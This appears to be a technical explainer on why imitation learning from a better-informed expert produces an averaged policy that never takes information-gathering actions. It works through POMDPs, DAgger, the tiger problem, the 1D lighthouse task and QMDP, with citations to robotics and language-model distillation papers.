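# Why imitating a better-informed expert yields policies that never gather information

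## An expert who sees more than its imitator

Imitation learning trains a machine to copy an expert's actions. The expert can be a person, a planning program or another trained system. The machine learns from examples of situations and what the expert did in each, and needs no score for its own performance.

In many applications the expert knows facts that the learner cannot observe. For example, a program that guides a simulated robot to a mug has the floor plan of the house and the position of the mug, while the robot has only a camera. We call such an expert an *informed expert* (also known as a privileged expert, or teacher) and the learner its *imitator*, or student. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, describe this arrangement as a common strategy. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, credit it with successes in autonomous driving,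 robotics and language models, but say its most notable failure is that it does not encourage actions whose only use is to gather information. The expert has nothing to find out, so it never searches, tests or waits, and the imitator has no examples of these actions to copy. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, introduced the term *imitation gap* for the resulting difference between what the expert does and what its best-fitting imitator does.

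### Acting on partial information

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) opens with a robot in a large office building. The corridors look much alike, so the robot may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of a floor but not know whether it is on the fourth floor or the seventh. Its true position is the *hidden state*, meaning the facts that matter to the task but that the robot cannot sense directly. An *observation* is what its sensors detect at a given moment. Its *history* is everything it has observed and done since the start of the run, or episode.

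The standard mathematical model of such a situation is the partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has six parts, (S, A, T, R, Ω, O):

- S is the set of possible states.
- A is the set of actions.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.
- Ω is the set of possible observations.
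- O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′.

The first four parts alone make up a Markov decision process, in which the agent always sees the state. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action. The informed expert's policy, πᴱ(a | s), can depend on the state s itself, while the imitator's policy, π(a | h), can depend only on its history h. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, sometimes with later rewards shrunk by a factor γ for each step of delay. J(π) is the average return of policy π. The imitator's best policy is the one with the highest J among policies that use only the history.

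Histories grow with every step, but the agent can condense its history into a *belief*, also called the posterior: a probability b(s) for each possible hidden state, given what it has observed. After an action a and an observation o, Bayes' rule yields the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum predicts where the action leads, the factor O weights each possible state by how well it fits the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues work through a corridor of four squares in which the third square holds the goal and the other three look identical. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The agent begins with a belief of one third on each of squares 1, 2 and 4. If it moves east and does not see the goal,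 its belief shifts to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, its belief becomes 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so it is probably against the eastern wall. A correctly computed belief keeps everything in the history that bears on the future, so an optimal policy can depend on the belief alone.

The model does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because in general every action does both. Kaelbling and colleagues consider this feature important. Stopping to ask the way delays the robot and improves its belief. Driving into a dead end and crashing also improves its belief. A *look* is any action that an agent takes for what it reveals, such as listening, probing, switching on a light, or waiting for a view to clear. Looks belong to the set A like all other actions, and often carry a small penalty. A look is valuable because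 it lets the agent make better choices afterwards, so it has no such value for an agent that already sees the state.

### Behaviour cloning and on-policy imitation

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning, the kind that trains an image classifier on labelled photographs. The expert performs the task many times. For every step the engineers store a pair: what the imitator would have had to go on at that moment, and the action that the expert took. The action serves as the label. Training then adjusts the imitator's policy until it predicts the labels as well as it can on average. Where the actions form a short list, the usual loss is the cross-entropy

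−Σₐ πᴱ(a | s) log π(a | h),

averaged over the recorded steps. If the expert always takes one definite action in a given state, this is simply minus the logarithm of the probability that the imitator assigned to that action: about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. Where the actions are continuous quantities such as joint movements, engineers commonly minimise the squared difference between the expert's output and the imitator's. With either loss, the expert's half of the comparison depends on the hidden state and the imitator's half does not.

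Behaviour cloning has a weakness even when the imitator sees everything the expert sees. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) analyses it. The recordings cover only situations the expert got into, so an imitator that errs once may reach a situation for which it has no examples, and err again. If it errs with probability ε per step in the expert's situations, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can be as high as T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

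Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), is the standard algorithm for *on-policy imitation*, in which the imitator acts and the expert labels. The first round is behaviour cloning. In the next round, the imitator's own policy runs the task, mistakes included, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. A new policy is trained on these pairs and all the earlier ones, and the cycle repeats. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost then grows like uTε, in proportion to the length of the task rather than its square. Here ε is the imitator's error in the situations it reaches itself, and u is a bound on the extra cost of a single wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

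The two methods can use the same loss. Xue, Ben and colleagues (2025), who train with a mixture of both in *VIRAL*, note that the methods differ only in whose runs supply the observations. DAgger therefore does not remove the difference in information between expert and imitator. The expert still uses the hidden state when it labels, so two situations that look the same to the imitator can still have different labels. In that case, as Mammadov and colleagues point out, the lowest attainable loss is above zero. More data cannot reduce it, and the ε in DAgger's guarantee has a floor.

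### Where informed experts come from

The cheapest informed expert is a route planner. The software already holds the map of a simulated house, so a shortest-path algorithm can generate any number of efficient routes to a target. *SPOC* (Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) used planners to generate its training data because human demonstrations on that scale are extremely expensive. The data contained millions of frames from about 200,000 computer-generated houses, and it was used to train a robot that has only colour cameras. Weihs and colleagues list other advantages that designers have given experts, including maps with every region labelled and the ability to run the simulation forward to see what will happen.

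An expert with a map doesn't need to search, even when searching is the whole task. In *Racing the Clock* (Meher, He and colleagues, 2026), a robot has to find as many objects of one kind, such as chairs, as it can within a fixed number of actions. One of the experts built for the paper is given the location of every target at the start, so it only has to plan an efficient route between them. Its routes can be close to optimal, but they never include a decision made without knowing what is behind a door. The robot has to make such decisions in every house, because it has only its camera images, an instruction and a countdown of its remaining actions.

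When a planner can't serve as the expert, for example because the task involves balance and grasping, engineers train the expert too. Song and colleagues describe two steps. First, reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward, produces a policy that receives the simulator's full state. Imitation then transfers that policy's behaviour to a second policy that receives only sensor data. This approach is appealing because the first policy can learn to act without also having to learn to interpret sensor data.

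Xue and colleagues trained a humanoid robot in this way to walk between two tables, put down one object and pick up another. Their expert received the positions of the objects and tables relative to the robot, the forces on its fingertips and the current stage of the task. The imitator received camera images and readings from its own joints. It succeeded in 54 of 59 consecutive trials on the real robot, so an imitator can succeed even when its expert has more information. Presumably a camera pointed at a table captures most of what the expert knew about it.

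The situation is different when the imitator has to act to uncover the facts it is missing. Mammadov and colleagues give the example of a small grid world. The expert sees all the cells around it, so it can get past the obstacles to the goal without ever needing to turn. The imitator sees only the three cells in front of it and has to turn to see what is beside it.

Language models can now learn from better-informed experts too. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) describes on-policy self-distillation, in which one model serves as both student and teacher. The student is given a problem and writes an attempt at it. The teacher is also given a reference solution, and it labels each position in the student's text with probabilities for the next word or part of a word. In the version that *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) examines, the teacher is a frozen copy of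 the model from which the student started, so its only advantage is the reference solution. As in DAgger, the student acts and the better-informed party labels what the student did. One difference from the robots is that a student could in principle work out the solution to a mathematical problem from its statement, whereas a robot cannot work out what is in the next room by reasoning alone.

Human experts can be better informed than a robot without anyone having planned it, because they have a sense the robot lacks. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, describe a fruit-picking robot that learns from human pickers. A picker reaches for a fruit that looks ripe, feels that it is too hard, and leaves it on the branch. The robot has cameras but no sense of touch. If it picks whatever looks ripe from one side, it will bring in a lot of unripe fruit.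 It would do better to turn a doubtful fruit around on the branch and inspect it from every side. No picker ever demonstrates this, because squeezing the fruit is a faster way to check. The pickers do gather information, but they do it by touch, so a robot that copied their reach and squeeze would learn nothing from those movements.

### Two doors and a tiger

A much smaller task contains the same difficulty and allows exact calculation. Kaelbling and colleagues introduced it as the tiger problem. An agent stands before two closed doors. Behind one is a tiger and behind the other a reward, here a pile of gold, and each door is equally likely to hide the tiger. The agent can open either door, or it can listen. The rewards depend on the action and on the hidden state:

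| Action | Tiger behind the left door | Tiger behind the right door |
|---|---|---|
| Open the left door | −100 | +10 |
| Open the right door | +10 | −100 |
| Listen | −1 | −1 |

In the original version, the agent hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves at random and the game restarts. Vuorio and colleagues ended the task when a door is opened, so the agent chooses a door only once. To simplify the explanation, they also assumed that listening always reveals which side the tiger is on. The rest of this report uses the single-choice version, with perfect hearing unless the text gives another figure.

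In this task, the hidden state is the tiger's side. The history is empty at first and then consists of what the agent has heard. The belief starts at 0.5 for each door. If hearing is perfect, one sound from the left makes the agent certain that the tiger is there. If hearing is 85% accurate, that sound raises the probability to 0.85, and a second sound from the same side raises it to about 0.97. Listening is purely a look because it changes only the agent's belief and leaves the tiger where it is.

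The informed expert knows where the tiger is, so it opens the other door at once and receives 10. It never listens first, because listening would reduce its return to 9 and it would learn nothing. In a thousand recorded runs, it would open each door about five hundred times and never listen. To the imitator, all thousand runs begin the same way, with two closed doors and an equal chance that the tiger is behind either. A policy that fits these recordings as closely as possible will therefore open each door about half the time, without listening first.

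## What the imitator converges to

The even split between the two doors is one case of a general result. Weihs and colleagues proved that an imitator with the lowest possible loss learns the *averaged policy*, which is the expert's action probabilities averaged over the hidden states that fit what the imitator has observed. In *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (2021), Warrington, Lavington and colleagues proved a closely related theorem for training on situations that can come from any policy's runs.

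### The proof

Let S be a state drawn at random from the training data, and let μ(s) be the probability of drawing state s. Here, a state includes everything that has happened in the episode so far. The imitator has access only to h = f(s), where f is a fixed function. If the imitator has a memory, h is its whole history; otherwise it is only the latest observation. The imitator can't distinguish two states with the same h, so its policy must treat them alike.

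Training minimises the expected cross-entropy

L(π) = E[ −Σₐ πᴱ(a | S) log π(a | f(S)) ],

where E is the average over μ. Weihs and colleagues' proposition is that the minimiser is

π̄(a | h) = E[ πᴱ(a | S) | f(S) = h ] = Σₛ μ(s | h) πᴱ(a | s).

Here μ(s | h) is the share of state s among all the training states that look like h.

To prove this, sort the training states into groups that look alike. The law of iterated expectations says that an overall average equals the average of the group averages, each weighted by the size of its group:

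L(π) = Σₕ μ(h) · E[ −Σₐ πᴱ(a | S) log π(a | h) | f(S) = h ].

Within a group, log π(a | h) is the same for every state. It can therefore come out of the inner average, which then applies only to the expert's probabilities:

L(π) = Σₕ μ(h) · [ −Σₐ π̄(a | h) log π(a | h) ].

The loss now depends on the expert's behaviour in individual states only through π̄. An expert that knows where the tiger is therefore gives the imitator the same loss function as one that tosses a coin to choose between the doors.

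The last step is Gibbs' inequality. For any two probability distributions p and q over the same actions,

−Σₐ p(a) log q(a) ≥ −Σₐ p(a) log p(a),

with equality only when q = p. (Since log x ≤ x − 1, the sum Σ p log(q/p) is at most Σ p(q/p − 1), which is at most zero.) The bracket for each h is therefore smallest when π(· | h) equals π̄(· | h). The imitator can choose its probabilities for each h separately, so setting all of them to π̄ minimises the whole sum.

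Suppose the tiger was behind the left door in 70% of the recorded runs, so the expert opened the right door in 70% of them. An imitator that opens the right door with probability q has an average loss of −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). This is 0.693 at q = 0.5, 0.611 at q = 0.7, 0.765 at q = 0.9 and 1.389 at q = 0.99. The minimum is at q = 0.7 because raising q further adds more loss in the 30% of runs where the expert opened the left door than it removes in the other 70%.

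If the expert acts the same way in every state of a group, the average equals the expert's own policy and the imitator can copy it exactly. Imitation can therefore work well even when the expert knows much more than the imitator, provided the extra knowledge rarely changes what the expert does. Where the expert's actions differ, the imitator behaves as if it drew one state at random from the group at every step and did what the expert would do there. Song and colleagues describe the averaged policy this way.

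### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the imitator can represent every policy that depends only on h, which real networks can't do. Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, showed that when the imitator has to come from a restricted family of policies, ranking the family by closeness to the expert gives the same order as ranking it by closeness to π̄. Training therefore pushes a small network toward π̄, as it does a large one, but the small network ends up further from it.

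Weihs and colleagues also assume that training reaches the minimum, though they acknowledge that gradient descent does not guarantee this in general. In on-policy self-distillation of language models, the standard method also alters the loss by capping how much any single candidate word can add to it. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, found that the cap removed at least 94% of the positive part of the loss in their tests. They also proved an averaging result, but they say it describes the loss without the cap.

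The third assumption is that μ stays fixed. In DAgger it changes, because each round adds situations from the imitator's latest runs. Warrington and colleagues analysed a simplified version in which each round trains only on runs of the previous round's policy. After one round, the imitator has the averaged policy at the first step of an episode. Its runs then produce the right mixture of situations at the second step, so the next round settles that step, and each later round settles one more. The unsettled steps lie further and further in the future, where discounting shrinks their weight, so the process approaches a fixed point. At that point, the imitator's policy is the average of the expert's under the belief that the imitator's own runs produce. The argument requires an exact minimum in every round, although Warrington and colleagues report that the procedure converges in practice without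 one.

The weights μ(s | h) come from the training data. They are a belief in the sense of Kaelbling and colleagues, but may not be the correct belief for the imitator when it acts. If 70% of the recorded tigers were on the left, the imitator opens the right door 70% of the time, even in a building where most tigers are on the right. The expert's actions in each state are the same in both buildings, and only the proportions of left and right tigers differ. When the imitator remembers its own past actions, the choice of training runs also affects which belief the average uses, as a later section discusses.

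### The loss that remains

When situations with different labels look alike, the lowest attainable loss is above zero. By the proof, the averaged policy attains this minimum, and its cross-entropy for a given h equals the entropy of π̄(· | h), which measures how unpredictable its actions are. For two equally likely doors, the entropy is log 2, or about 0.693.

Some of this may come from the expert's own randomness, which has nothing to do with hidden facts. To separate the two, subtract the entropy of the expert's policy from the cross-entropy. The result is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σₐ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)), which is zero only when p and q match. Because the subtracted term doesn't depend on the imitator, both losses have the same minimiser. Feng and colleagues showed that the divergence splits exactly in two:

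E[KL(πᴱ ‖ π)] = E[KL(πᴱ ‖ π̄)] + E[KL(π̄ ‖ π)].

Training can change only the second term on the right, because the first does not contain the imitator's policy. The first term equals I(A; S | H), the conditional mutual information between the expert's action A and the state S given the imitator's history H, which is treated as a random variable. It measures how much someone who already knew the history would learn about the state by watching the expert act. In the tiger problem, someone who sees the informed expert open the right door learns for certain that the tiger is behind the left one, so the remaining loss is the full log 2.

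Hossain and colleagues reached the same result for language models in September 2026. Their student sees z, which consists of a problem and the text written so far, and their teacher also sees a privileged context R, such as a reference solution. The student with the lowest expected divergence reproduces the teacher's next-word probabilities averaged over the contexts compatible with z, and the smallest possible loss is I(A; R | Z = z). Their proof expands the divergence directly instead of starting from the cross-entropy, but it uses the same fact, that the student's part of the loss depends on the teacher only through the teacher's average.

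A student could in principle work out a solution from the problem alone. There would be nothing hidden to average over given z, and no remaining loss, so Hossain and colleagues limit the proposition to information that the student does not recover. To test whether there was such information, they cut off failed attempts by a model with 1.7 billion parameters and let it continue with or without the reference solution. It reached the correct answer in 77% of continuations with the solution and 37% without, so the solution contained something that this model couldn't supply itself.

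Because of this averaging, more data also cannot lower the remaining loss. A million recordings of the tiger's doors only give a more accurate estimate of the 50–50 split than a thousand do. A larger network brings the imitator closer to π̄, where the loss is still I(A; S | H). *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) makes the same point about self-distillation, and *DemoPSD* (2026) adds that the gap remains whatever the student's capacity. The gap can be closed only by changing what the imitator observes or how the expert behaves.

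Further training can do harm. *DemoPSD* explains that each training example pushes the student partly towards the average and partly towards the right answer for that example. Early on, the shared push dominates and results improve quickly. As the student approaches the average, the shared push fades and the example-specific one takes over, so the student begins to memorise links between particular problems and their solutions. A household robot might similarly memorise that the house with green curtains has its mug in the kitchen, which lowers the loss on the training houses but doesn't help in a new one.

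Hossain and colleagues also show that the entropy of the averaged policy is at least the average entropy of the teacher's policies, so the best-fitting student is, on average, at least as unpredictable as its teacher. Their training runs are consistent with this. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the student's entropy reached 0.70 under the standard method, and the share of positions where its top choice matched the teacher's fell from 0.932 to 0.888. When they trained only on attempts that had ended in a correct answer, where the reference solution gave the teacher little advantage, entropy reached 0.49 and agreement stayed at 0.931. But the cap on the loss may also have contributed to this difference, and with a 4-billion-parameter model the difference lasted for only about two thirds of training.

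A student can learn nothing from imitating a teacher that always succeeds. Feng and colleagues constructed an example in which a student writes a string of T binary digits and succeeds only if all of them are the same. The student initially picks each digit by a fair coin flip, so it succeeds with probability 2^(1−T), or about 0.2% for T = 10. The teacher sees the student's complete attempt in advance and answers with its final digit at every position. If the teacher wrote the string itself, all the digits would match and it would always succeed. But at each position the student has not yet produced its final digit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever came before. The teacher's answers therefore average to 50–50 at every position, which is already the student's policy, so exact training leaves the student unchanged.

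The size of the remaining loss does not say how much reward the imitator gives up. Warrington and colleagues can guarantee that the imitator matches the expert's return only when the divergence is exactly zero. If it is even slightly above zero, the return can be arbitrarily low, because a rare difference in behaviour may be a very costly one. Song and colleagues obtain a guarantee by limiting the stakes. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the averaged policy falls short of the expert by at most

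2 Σₜ E[1 − maxₛ bₜ(s)],

where bₜ is the correct belief at step t and the average is over the averaged policy's own runs. If the imitator is always 99% sure of the state, an episode of three steps can cost it at most 0.06. At the tiger's doors the first step alone contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the bound rules nothing out.

### Mean actions and majority votes

With squared error, the usual loss for continuous actions such as steering angles, the imitator averages the actions themselves. If A is the expert's action and m is the imitator's output for a given h, then

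E[(A − m)² | h] = Var(A | h) + (E[A | h] − m)².

The variance does not depend on m, so training cannot reduce it, and the best output is the mean action, E[A | h]. Cross-entropy also has a part that training cannot reduce, but here the best output may be an action the expert would never take. If half the drivers in the recordings pass a post on the left and half on the right, the mean steering angle points the car straight at the post.

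*Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) reports almost exactly this with a robot arm that had to push a block past an obstacle. Of 100 demonstrations, half went left and half went right. The policy trained by behaviour cloning with squared error pushed the block forward into the obstacle. In *ABC* (2022), an agent had to leave a corner for one of two targets, and the combined data contained 1,000 efficient routes to each. At the start, the behaviour-cloned policy produced an action of −0.07, close to the mean of the two directions, and it earned no meaningful reward.

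The effect was milder on real roads. *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023) compared steering networks on three stretches of road where a side road branched off. A network that predicted a single angle by regression swerved towards the side road in 89% of passes, and one that chose among discrete angles did so in 44%. Each figure comes from nine passes, with slight swerves counted as half. The safety driver did not intervene less often over the whole route when the network swerved less, presumably because little of the route offered a choice of direction.

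In these experiments the demonstrations split because either way round was acceptable, and the imitator had all the information it needed. A policy that can represent two separate peaks therefore solves the problem completely. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) argues for such policies in driving, because left and right turns at a junction can both be valid. In the tiger problem, the demonstrations split because the expert knew which door hid the tiger, which the imitator did not know. A policy with two peaks opens one of the doors instead of walking into the wall between them, but it opens the wrong one half the time.

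The trained imitator can also take its most probable action every time instead of drawing one at random. This turns the average into a majority vote among the hidden states, weighted by how often each occurred in training. With the tiger on the left in 70% of episodes, the averaged policy opens the safe door with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 and has an average return of −36.2. The majority vote always opens the right-hand door, which is correct 70% of the time, and averages −23. Listening first would earn 9. The vote depends only on how often the expert chose each action, not on how bad it is to be wrong.

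The result also depends on the direction of the divergence. Feng and colleagues note that minimising KL(π ‖ πᴱ) instead of KL(πᴱ ‖ π) produces a normalised geometric mean of the expert's probabilities. This mean multiplies probabilities across the possible states, so an action gets probability zero if the expert gives it probability zero in any of them. In the tiger problem, the informed expert's probabilities rule out all three actions this way, and the loss is infinite whatever the imitator does. The method can work only if the expert gives some probability to alternatives.

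### The one-dimensional lighthouse

Weihs and colleagues illustrate the result with a task they call the 1D-Lighthouse. An agent starts at position 0 in a corridor of cells numbered from −N to N. The goal is equally likely to be at either end. At each step the agent moves one cell left or right. It sees i cells in each direction and remembers everything it has seen and done. The informed expert knows which end holds the goal and walks straight there in N steps.

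An agent without that knowledge should choose an end and walk towards it. After N − i steps the end comes into view. The goal is either there, i steps away, or at the other end, 2N − i steps away. These cases are equally likely, so the agent has N steps left on average, and the whole journey takes 2N − i steps on average.

Weihs and colleagues draw the training states uniformly, so the agent's past moves give no clue to the goal's location. Whenever the agent has seen neither end, the goal is on the left in half of the states that match its history and on the right in the other half. The expert's labels split the same way, so the imitator learns their average and moves in each direction with probability 0.5. Once the agent has seen an end, its history determines where the goal is, so all the labels agree and the imitator copies the expert exactly.

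Until then it follows a random walk. From position x, it moves to x + 1 or x − 1 with equal probability, so the average of its squared position after the step is x² + 1. The squared distance from the start therefore grows by 1 per step on average. The walk ends when the distance first reaches N − i, so it takes (N − i)² steps on average. The remaining journey averages N steps, as before, for a total of (N − i)² + N.

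For a corridor with N = 10, the average numbers of steps are:

| Cells seen each way | Averaged policy | Walking to one end first | Informed expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 19 | 10 |
| 3 | 59 | 17 | 10 |
| 5 | 35 | 15 | 10 |
| 7 | 19 | 13 | 10 |
| 9 | 11 | 11 | 10 |

The penalty grows with the square of the distance the agent has to cover before it sees anything. In a corridor twice as long, with a view of one cell, the averaged policy needs 381 steps and the sensible walk 39. (Weihs and colleagues also trained imitators on a two-dimensional lighthouse, whose results come later.)

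The other ways of averaging give different behaviour in the same corridor. If the agent could move by any amount between −1 and 1, squared error would give a mean action of 0, and the agent would never leave the start. A majority vote is tied until an end comes into view. If the agent breaks every tie in the same direction, it walks to one end and needs 19 steps, the fewest possible with its view. In a trained network, however, small errors in the probabilities would break the ties. These errors may favour right in one cell and left in the next, so the agent could shuttle between the two cells for a long time.

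Walking to one end is faster than the random walk but has a higher training loss. An agent that moves right with probability 0.99 until an end comes into view, and then copies the expert, needs just over 19 steps on average. At every step before an end comes into view, its expected cross-entropy is −0.5 log 0.99 − 0.5 log 0.01, or about 2.31, compared with 0.693 for the random walk. If it moved right with certainty, its loss would be infinite, because half of the labels are "left". Training that lowers the loss would therefore turn an agent that needs about 19 steps into one that needs 91.

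## Why looking receives zero probability

The averaged policy gives probability only to actions that the expert takes in at least one hidden state. Let Q*(s, a) be the highest return available to someone who knows that the state is s and takes action a next, and let V*(s) be the maximum of Q*(s, a) over all actions a. In state s, an optimal informed expert takes only actions for which Q*(s, a) equals V*(s).

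### The proof

Take a history h and an action a. Suppose that in every hidden state compatible with h, some other action has a higher Q*. Then the expert never takes a in any of these states, so

π̄(a | h) = Σₛ μ(s | h) πᴱ(a | s) = Σₛ μ(s | h) · 0 = 0.

The action that beats looking may differ from state to state. In the tiger problem, opening the right door beats listening when the tiger is on the left, and opening the left door beats listening when it is on the right. If a single action beat listening in both cases, nobody should listen, and giving it zero probability would do no harm. It does harm here because the imitator doesn't know which door to open.

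Most looks meet the condition. Suppose a look costs c, takes one step and leaves the hidden state as it was. With a discount factor γ, its value to someone who knows the state is

Q*(s, look) = −c + γV*(s),

which falls short of V*(s) by c + (1 − γ)V*(s). The first part is the price of the look and the second is the price of the delay. Without discounting only the first part remains, so listening for the tiger is worth 9 to the expert and opening the safe door is worth 10. An exception can arise when V*(s) is negative. Discounting then makes it attractive to put off the bad outcome, and even an expert with nothing to learn may prefer to look.

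Different training data can't raise the probability of listening above zero, because it changes only the weights μ(s | h), and zero times any weight is zero. Suppose engineers collect training data by taking random actions, so that the agent has already listened in some situations. The expert labels these situations with the door away from the tiger, and the imitator learns to use what it hears. But at the start of an episode, the expert still labels every situation "left door" or "right door", so the imitator never listens.

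A neural network usually gives every action a tiny probability or more, but training keeps lowering the probability of looking. If the tiger imitator listens with probability p and splits the rest evenly between the doors, its loss at the start is 0.693 − log(1 − p). At p = 0.1 this is 0.799. The loss falls steadily as p approaches zero, even though an imitator that listens more often earns more.

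### The safe option

The proof does not depend on what an action reveals, so it also shows that the averaged policy never takes a *safe option*, an action that gives a tolerable reward in every hidden state but is best in none. Suppose the tiger's room has an exit, and leaving through it gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. The informed expert never leaves, because it can always open a door with a reward of 10. The averaged policy never leaves either, and instead opens a door at random, for an average reward of −45.

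If the imitator can listen, it can earn 9, which is better than leaving. If listening is impossible or carries a penalty above 8, leaving is its best choice. Weihs and colleagues built a task with an option like leaving. One door always gives a modest reward but opens only with a code. Of the other doors, one gives a larger reward and the rest give a penalty. The expert knows which door gives the largest reward, so it never enters the code.

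### Ties and noisy experts

The proof requires looking to be strictly worse than some other action in every state. If listening is free and there is no discounting, the expert earns 10 whether or not it listens first, so the proof no longer applies. If the expert listens first in a fraction q of episodes, the imitator does too, and its average return is 10q − 45(1 − q), which is −17.5 at q = 0.5. If the expert always listened first, the imitator would earn 10, as much as the expert, but a planner that prefers shorter plans would set q to zero. The imitator's return therefore depends on how the expert breaks ties, not on how useful listening is to the imitator.

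The imitator also gives looking some probability if the expert sometimes acts at random. If the expert picks one of the three actions at random in 3% of its choices, the imitator learns to listen 1% of the time. This barely changes its return, and the imitator never listens if engineers have it always take its most probable action.

An expert that makes small mistakes more often than large ones is more useful. Suppose it takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)/τ), where a larger τ means more noise. At τ = 1, it listens 27% of the time, because listening is only slightly worse than opening the safe door, and it almost never opens the tiger's door. The expert's return drops from 10 to about 9.6. The imitator's rises from −45 to about −31, because it now listens 27% of the time before choosing a door. More noise helps further, but the probability of listening stays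 below one half because the expert is more likely to open the safe door than to listen in each state.

Always taking the most probable action can now work well. At τ = 2, the imitator's initial probabilities are 38% for listening and 31% for each door. The expert prefers opening a door to listening in both states, but it prefers a different door in each, so the imitator's probability of opening a door is split between the two. Listening is therefore the most probable first action. After the imitator hears the tiger, the safe door has a probability of 62%, so it opens that door and earns 9, the best possible return.

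Adding one more action can undo this success. Suppose the agent can also wait, with a penalty of 0.5 and without hearing anything. Waiting is a smaller mistake for the expert than listening, so the noisy expert waits more often than it listens. At τ = 2, the imitator's most probable first action is now waiting, at 33%, compared with 25% for listening and 21% for each door. Because the imitator learns nothing by waiting, it faces the same probabilities on the next turn and waits again. The noisy expert's action probabilities reflect how small a mistake each action is for the expert, not how much it would help the imitator.

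### Experts who still have something to find out

An expert that knows more than the imitator but not everything may also need to look. The proof then applies to the expert's information instead of the full state. A look gets zero probability if the expert has a better action whatever it might know at that point. For example, the fruit pickers described earlier never turn a doubtful fruit around on the branch, because squeezing it is quicker whatever they have seen so far.

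If the expert and the imitator lack the same fact and can look for it in the same way, the imitator does learn to look, though it may stop too soon. In the tiger problem with hearing that is 85% accurate, the best policy is to listen until one side has three more sounds than the other, when the probability that the tiger is there reaches 99.5%. An expert that heard one extra sound before the imitator arrived still needs to listen, so the imitator learns to begin by listening.

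After two sounds from the left, the expert opens the right door if its extra sound also came from the left, and otherwise keeps listening. The imitator doesn't observe the extra sound. Given two sounds from the left, there is an 83% chance that the extra one came from the left too, so the imitator opens the right door with probability 0.83. Because it has only two sounds as evidence, it meets the tiger 3% of the time when it opens the door, compared with about 0.5% for the expert.

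### Looks that come free on the way

Some actions reveal information while also making progress towards the goal. If such an action is the expert's best move in some hidden states, the imitator takes it with a probability equal to the combined probability of those states. This is how the imitator, walking randomly in the lighthouse corridor, eventually gets close enough to see one of the ends.

The imitator doesn't choose steps for the information they reveal. Suppose a building has two staircases, one of which passes a window overlooking every room where the goal might be. If the staircase with the window is the shorter route in 20% of the training episodes, the imitator takes it 20% of the time. If it is one step longer in every episode, the imitator never takes it, although an agent that didn't know where the goal was might take the extra step to see the rooms.

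Imitation avoids this problem when the agent receives the necessary information regardless of what it does. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) formalize this as the *deterministic filter condition* in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*. The first observation must determine the first state, and the previous state, the action and the new observation must together determine each later state. The history then always identifies the current state, so the averaged policy is the same as the expert's.

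Cai and colleagues prove that, under this condition, an imitator can learn using a number of episodes and an amount of computation that are polynomial in the size of the problem. The result tolerates small errors. If the probability of misidentifying the state at any point in an episode is at most ε, and each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the imitator loses at most Hε in total reward over H steps. With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.1 out of a possible 100. The tiger problem fails the condition at the first step, because the agent can't tell from two closed doors where the tiger is. This is true even if its hearing is perfect, since it has heard nothing yet.

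### Averaging values instead of actions

Training on the expert's actions discards how much better the best action was. If the imitator could learn the expert's values instead, it could average those and choose afterwards. Robot planners used this rule before anyone applied it to imitation. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced it as QMDP. It gives each action the score

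Σₛ b(s) Q*(s, a),

where b is the current belief, and takes the action with the highest score. The table compares the two kinds of averaging at the start of the tiger problem, including the exit and the uninformative wait.

| Action | Q*, tiger on the left | Q*, tiger on the right | Probability under action averaging | Score under value averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left door | −100 | 10 | 0.5 | −45 |
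| Open the right door | 10 | −100 | 0.5 | −45 |
| Leave for 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Listen | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Wait for 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 |

When the agent can only listen or open one of the two doors, action averaging opens a door at once and value averaging listens. If hearing is perfect, the value-averaging agent then opens the safe door and earns 9, which matches the score for listening. If hearing is 85% accurate, it listens until it has heard three more sounds from one side than from the other, because opening a door then scores 9.4 and listening scores 9. This is the best policy described above, but it earns only about 5.2 on average because the agent usually has to listen several times.

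The score of 9 is too high because it is calculated as if the agent would know where the tiger is after listening once. *Data-driven Planning via Imitation Learning* (Choudhury, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2017) says that QMDP amounts to assuming that all uncertainty will be gone after the next action. The assumption applies to every action, whether or not it reveals anything, so listening would score 9 even for a deaf agent.

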